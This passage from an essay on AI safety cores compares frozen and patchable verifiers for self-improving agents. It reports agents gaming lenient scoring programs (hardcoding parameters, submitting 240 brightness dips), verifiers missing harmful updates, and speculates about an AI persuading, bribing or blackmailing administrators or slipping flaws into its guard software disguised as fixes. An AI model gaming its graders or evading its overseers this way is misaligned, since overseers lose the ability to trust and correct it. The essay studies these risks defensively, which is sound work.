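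Li and colleagues kept the definition of a valid proof fixed but let the problems change. When agents mastered a problem, the runtime replaced it, often with a harder one. In a comparison run that kept the same 76 problems throughout, the best agent solved only 32.0% of the final test. Each experiment ran only once, so the exact difference is uncertain. Li and colleagues note that their fixed verifier suits mathematics, where the standard of correctness does not change. They contrast it with a system whose evaluator changes along with the agents, for tasks that may have no fixed right answer.

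*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a similar division. The agent can propose changes to its "genome", which contains its prompts, tools, skills and notes. A "kernel", which the agent cannot write to, scores its work and decides which changes to accept. The kernel rejects a change that alters any of the kernel's own files, noticeably lowers test scores or makes the agent more than 1.5 times as expensive to run. It holds back any unusually large improvement until a person has reviewed it.

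The agent could not change this kernel, which Ganesan calls immutable, but Ganesan repeatedly corrected it and the scoring programs it used over six days of research in October 2026. In four cases, agents had exploited a scoring program that was too lenient, usually within one round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. An agent reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by turning four other parameters into constants in the code. In a search for planets passing in front of stars, an agent noticed that the rules gave unlimited credit for single dips in brightness and submitted 240 of them.

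Two of the verifiers Ganesan wrote remained exploitable for a full round of the search before Ganesan fixed them. If the kernel and its verifiers had been frozen at the start, the agents could have kept exploiting them for as long as the system ran. In two of the four cases, the agents described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so an agent that didn't report its exploit would have been harder to catch.

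Ganesan also tried replacing human approval of verifiers with three automatic checks. The kernel tested each agent-written verifier on examples with known answers, another agent tried to fool the verifier, and a third agent checked the final result without seeing the verifier. In one of three runs, the verifier gave better objects lower scores, and none of the checks caught the error because they tested only whether it accepted the right objects, not how it ranked them.

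The experiment provides less evidence about self-improvement. The kernel rejected the only change the agent wrote for itself, because it doubled the cost, so every discovery came from the original genome. The agents found flaws in their graders without first having to become more capable.

### Harmful updates that look the same to the verifier

A fixed verifier can also work as designed and still miss harm. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The verifier checks only the task score and the number of steps. Four changes to the agent's program all had a task score of 50 in five steps, but two had a safety score of 50 and the other two had a safety score of 0.

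Let r(u) be everything the verifier reads about an update u, and let g be its decision rule. If r(u) = r(v), then

g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).

Whatever its threshold, the verifier must accept both updates or reject both. In terms of the earlier conditional, the core meets its specification, but the specification did not cover the sushi. Duan and colleagues found such pairs in four of the six simulated environments they searched, and among written memories for customer-service agents.

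Their method, DoppelVet, puts another check around the existing verifier:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gives the verifier exactly the same readings but makes the agent behave visibly differently.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. It asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative, then asks again with the order reversed and averages the two scores.
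4. It keeps the proposed update only if the risk is low enough and the update passes some simple automatic checks. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

Duan and colleagues measured how often a model gives a random harmful update a higher risk score than a random safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Nine language models averaged 0.762 when they judged each program update by itself and 0.940 when they compared pairs. For the customer-service memories, the average rose from 0.681 to 0.826.

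They also followed 464 starting programs through ten successive updates, with later monitoring and rollback switched off. The table shows the percentage of starting programs with each outcome.

| Method | Accepted a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| Judging each update by itself | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
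| Four critics judging each update by itself | 12.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

DoppelVet also kept about 90% of the safe updates, so it did not achieve this just by rejecting nearly everything. The improvement was much smaller in new customer-service conversations, where the agent broke a policy in 34 of 176 with DoppelVet, compared with 40 with the original verifier.

Comparing pairs adds little when the judge is already very good. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.994 on program updates when it judged them singly and 0.996 when it compared pairs, so seeing the agent's full behaviour was nearly enough for it. A frozen core that reads only the score and the step count would not benefit from a better judge unless somebody changed what the core reads.

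DoppelVet is a compensating measure with the same disadvantage as a firewall around an old controller. The language model that makes the comparison becomes part of the safety core, but it is far too large for anyone to verify. Its owners can at least replace it with a better model without changing the original verifier. Even a good comparison shows only that one update looks safer than another, and both may be unsafe.

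### How far the hardware record carries over

The 2026 experiments lasted only days or a few generations, which is too short to show how a core for AI would age. Boot ROMs and industrial controllers have a much longer record, but some of the conditions are different.

A capable AI can search for flaws in the core that guards it, whereas an iPhone's apps do not normally look for flaws in the phone's boot ROM. The AI may also get better at this search while the core stays the same. If it does, the discovery rate r in the survival model would rise with each new version of the AI. The AI would also have easier access than most attackers. People had to connect a cable to exploit the boot ROMs in phones, but a core that checks an AI's proofs or updates has to read input from that AI all the time.

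An AI can exploit a flaw in the core without intending any harm. Suppose that one in every 1,000 changes it tries exploits a flaw and therefore scores higher than any legitimate change. A search that tries 1,000 changes has a 63% chance of including at least one exploit, and a search that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the system keeps the change with the highest score, it will probably keep an exploit. Ganesan's records contain some evidence of this effect. In eight of 39 runs that scored higher than the solution they started from, at least part of the gain came from a scoring program that later needed correction.

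However, an AI on a guarded server cannot easily repeat Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One, because it cannot physically disturb the power supply or take the chip to a laboratory. It would need a person's help or a purely software attack on the hardware, such as Rowhammer.

The specification is a bigger problem for AI than it was for boot ROMs. A signature is valid if a mathematical relation holds between the program, the signature and the key. Attackers may learn to forge signatures, but the relation does not change. Whether an action is harmful, however, depends on the rest of the world, which does change. If a DNA synthesis machine accepts only orders that come with a proof of safety, somebody has to define a safe order. A definition written in 2026 could exclude every dangerous sequence known at the time and still allow a pathogen designed in 2030.

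A broader rule, such as one against making anything that could cause an epidemic, would last longer. But a small core cannot apply it, because deciding whether a new sequence could cause an epidemic requires extensive knowledge of biology. The designer must therefore choose between a narrow rule that a verified core can check and a broad rule that needs a large, unverified system to apply it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to specify, such as keeping out anyone without valid credentials. They leave open which general principles for AI could be made precise enough for hardware to enforce.

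However, a core that runs as software on a company's own servers can be replaced in hours if its owners allow it. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz error on the day they learned of it, whereas Europe took almost 16 years to correct TCAS. In the earlier comparison of frozen and patchable cores, such a short delay almost eliminates exposure to known flaws. This advantage disappears if the core is in the chips, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, or if other people run their own copies of the AI.

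Replacing the core does not undo what the old one allowed. A self-improving AI may have kept hundreds of changes that a flawed verifier approved, and later changes may depend on them. Owners therefore need a record of accepted changes and a way to return to an earlier version. The Infinity Machine and DoppelVet both have these, although neither can reverse what an agent has done in the outside world.

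### Firm rules in a document meant to change

Applying a broad rule takes judgement, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, relies largely on the AI's own judgement. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally favours good values and practical wisdom over strict rules, partly because rules may fail to anticipate a situation.

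Anthropic still keeps some firm rules, which it calls hard constraints. One is that Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic explains that such rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. The company therefore reserves them for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour.

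Anthropic can revise these constraints, although they are fixed for Claude. According to Storyboard18, the company describes the constitution as a "living document" and has already replaced a 2023 version. If the wording of a hard constraint becomes outdated, Anthropic can change it before training the next model. It may well need to, because what counts as meaningful help depends on what people can already do without it.

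Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, and the trained model then has to interpret and follow the rules itself. The constitution is not a safety core, because no separate component stops Claude from breaking a rule. If the training goes wrong, the same fault could affect both Claude's behaviour and its understanding of the rules. Anthropic therefore also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, so that people can correct a model with flawed values.

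Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution. The models' contributions may have improved it, but they also gave existing AI models some influence over the rules for later ones.

### The best case for a fixed core

The best argument for freezing a core is that any way to repair it is also a way to weaken it. Persuasion cannot make a chip accept an invalid proof, but an AI that cannot defeat a proof checker may find it easier to persuade an administrator to replace the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they regard small, powerful groups as obvious targets.

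The AI may also help make the repair. Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's software, including its verifiers, with Claude's help, and the agents it guarded were also Claude models. Nothing suggests that this caused any of the errors. But if owners rely on an AI to write and review changes to the software that guards it, a dishonest AI could insert a flaw that looks like a correction.

Owners could weaken the core without any help from an AI. A core costs them money whenever it rejects a profitable change, and a competitor's core may be less strict. The change that Ganesan's kernel rejected would have raised the test score by 0.017 at twice the cost, and Ganesan considers whether to accept that tradeoff a policy question for a human. Raising the limit once might be reasonable, but if an owner raises it whenever it blocks a change, it no longer limits anything. People's standards may also shift.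 Goertzel expects living with a superhuman AI to change what people want, so even a Goal Evaluator that faithfully followed their wishes would gradually move away from the original goals.

A frozen core would prevent all of this and be easier for outsiders to trust. A regulator or a rival company could inspect it once and then confirm that it had not changed. With a patchable core, they would have to trust everyone who holds the signing key for as long as the AI runs. The earlier comparison of exposures included only attackers who take over the update channel. If legitimate owners might also use the channel to remove protection, the rate c should be higher, which strengthens the case for freezing the core.

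Freezing the core does not stop owners from running the AI without it on another computer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a worldwide standard that covers all sufficiently powerful hardware. Such a standard would put the same core in millions of chips, so a single hidden flaw would affect all of them.

The argument also depends on whether an AI could more easily fool the people in charge or find a flaw in the core, and nobody has measured this for a highly capable AI. If the core only checks proofs in a well-understood logic and has itself been verified, people are probably the weaker part, and freezing the core is reasonable. If the core has to recognise harm, it is probably the weaker part, because its definition of harm will become outdated even if the AI never attacks it.
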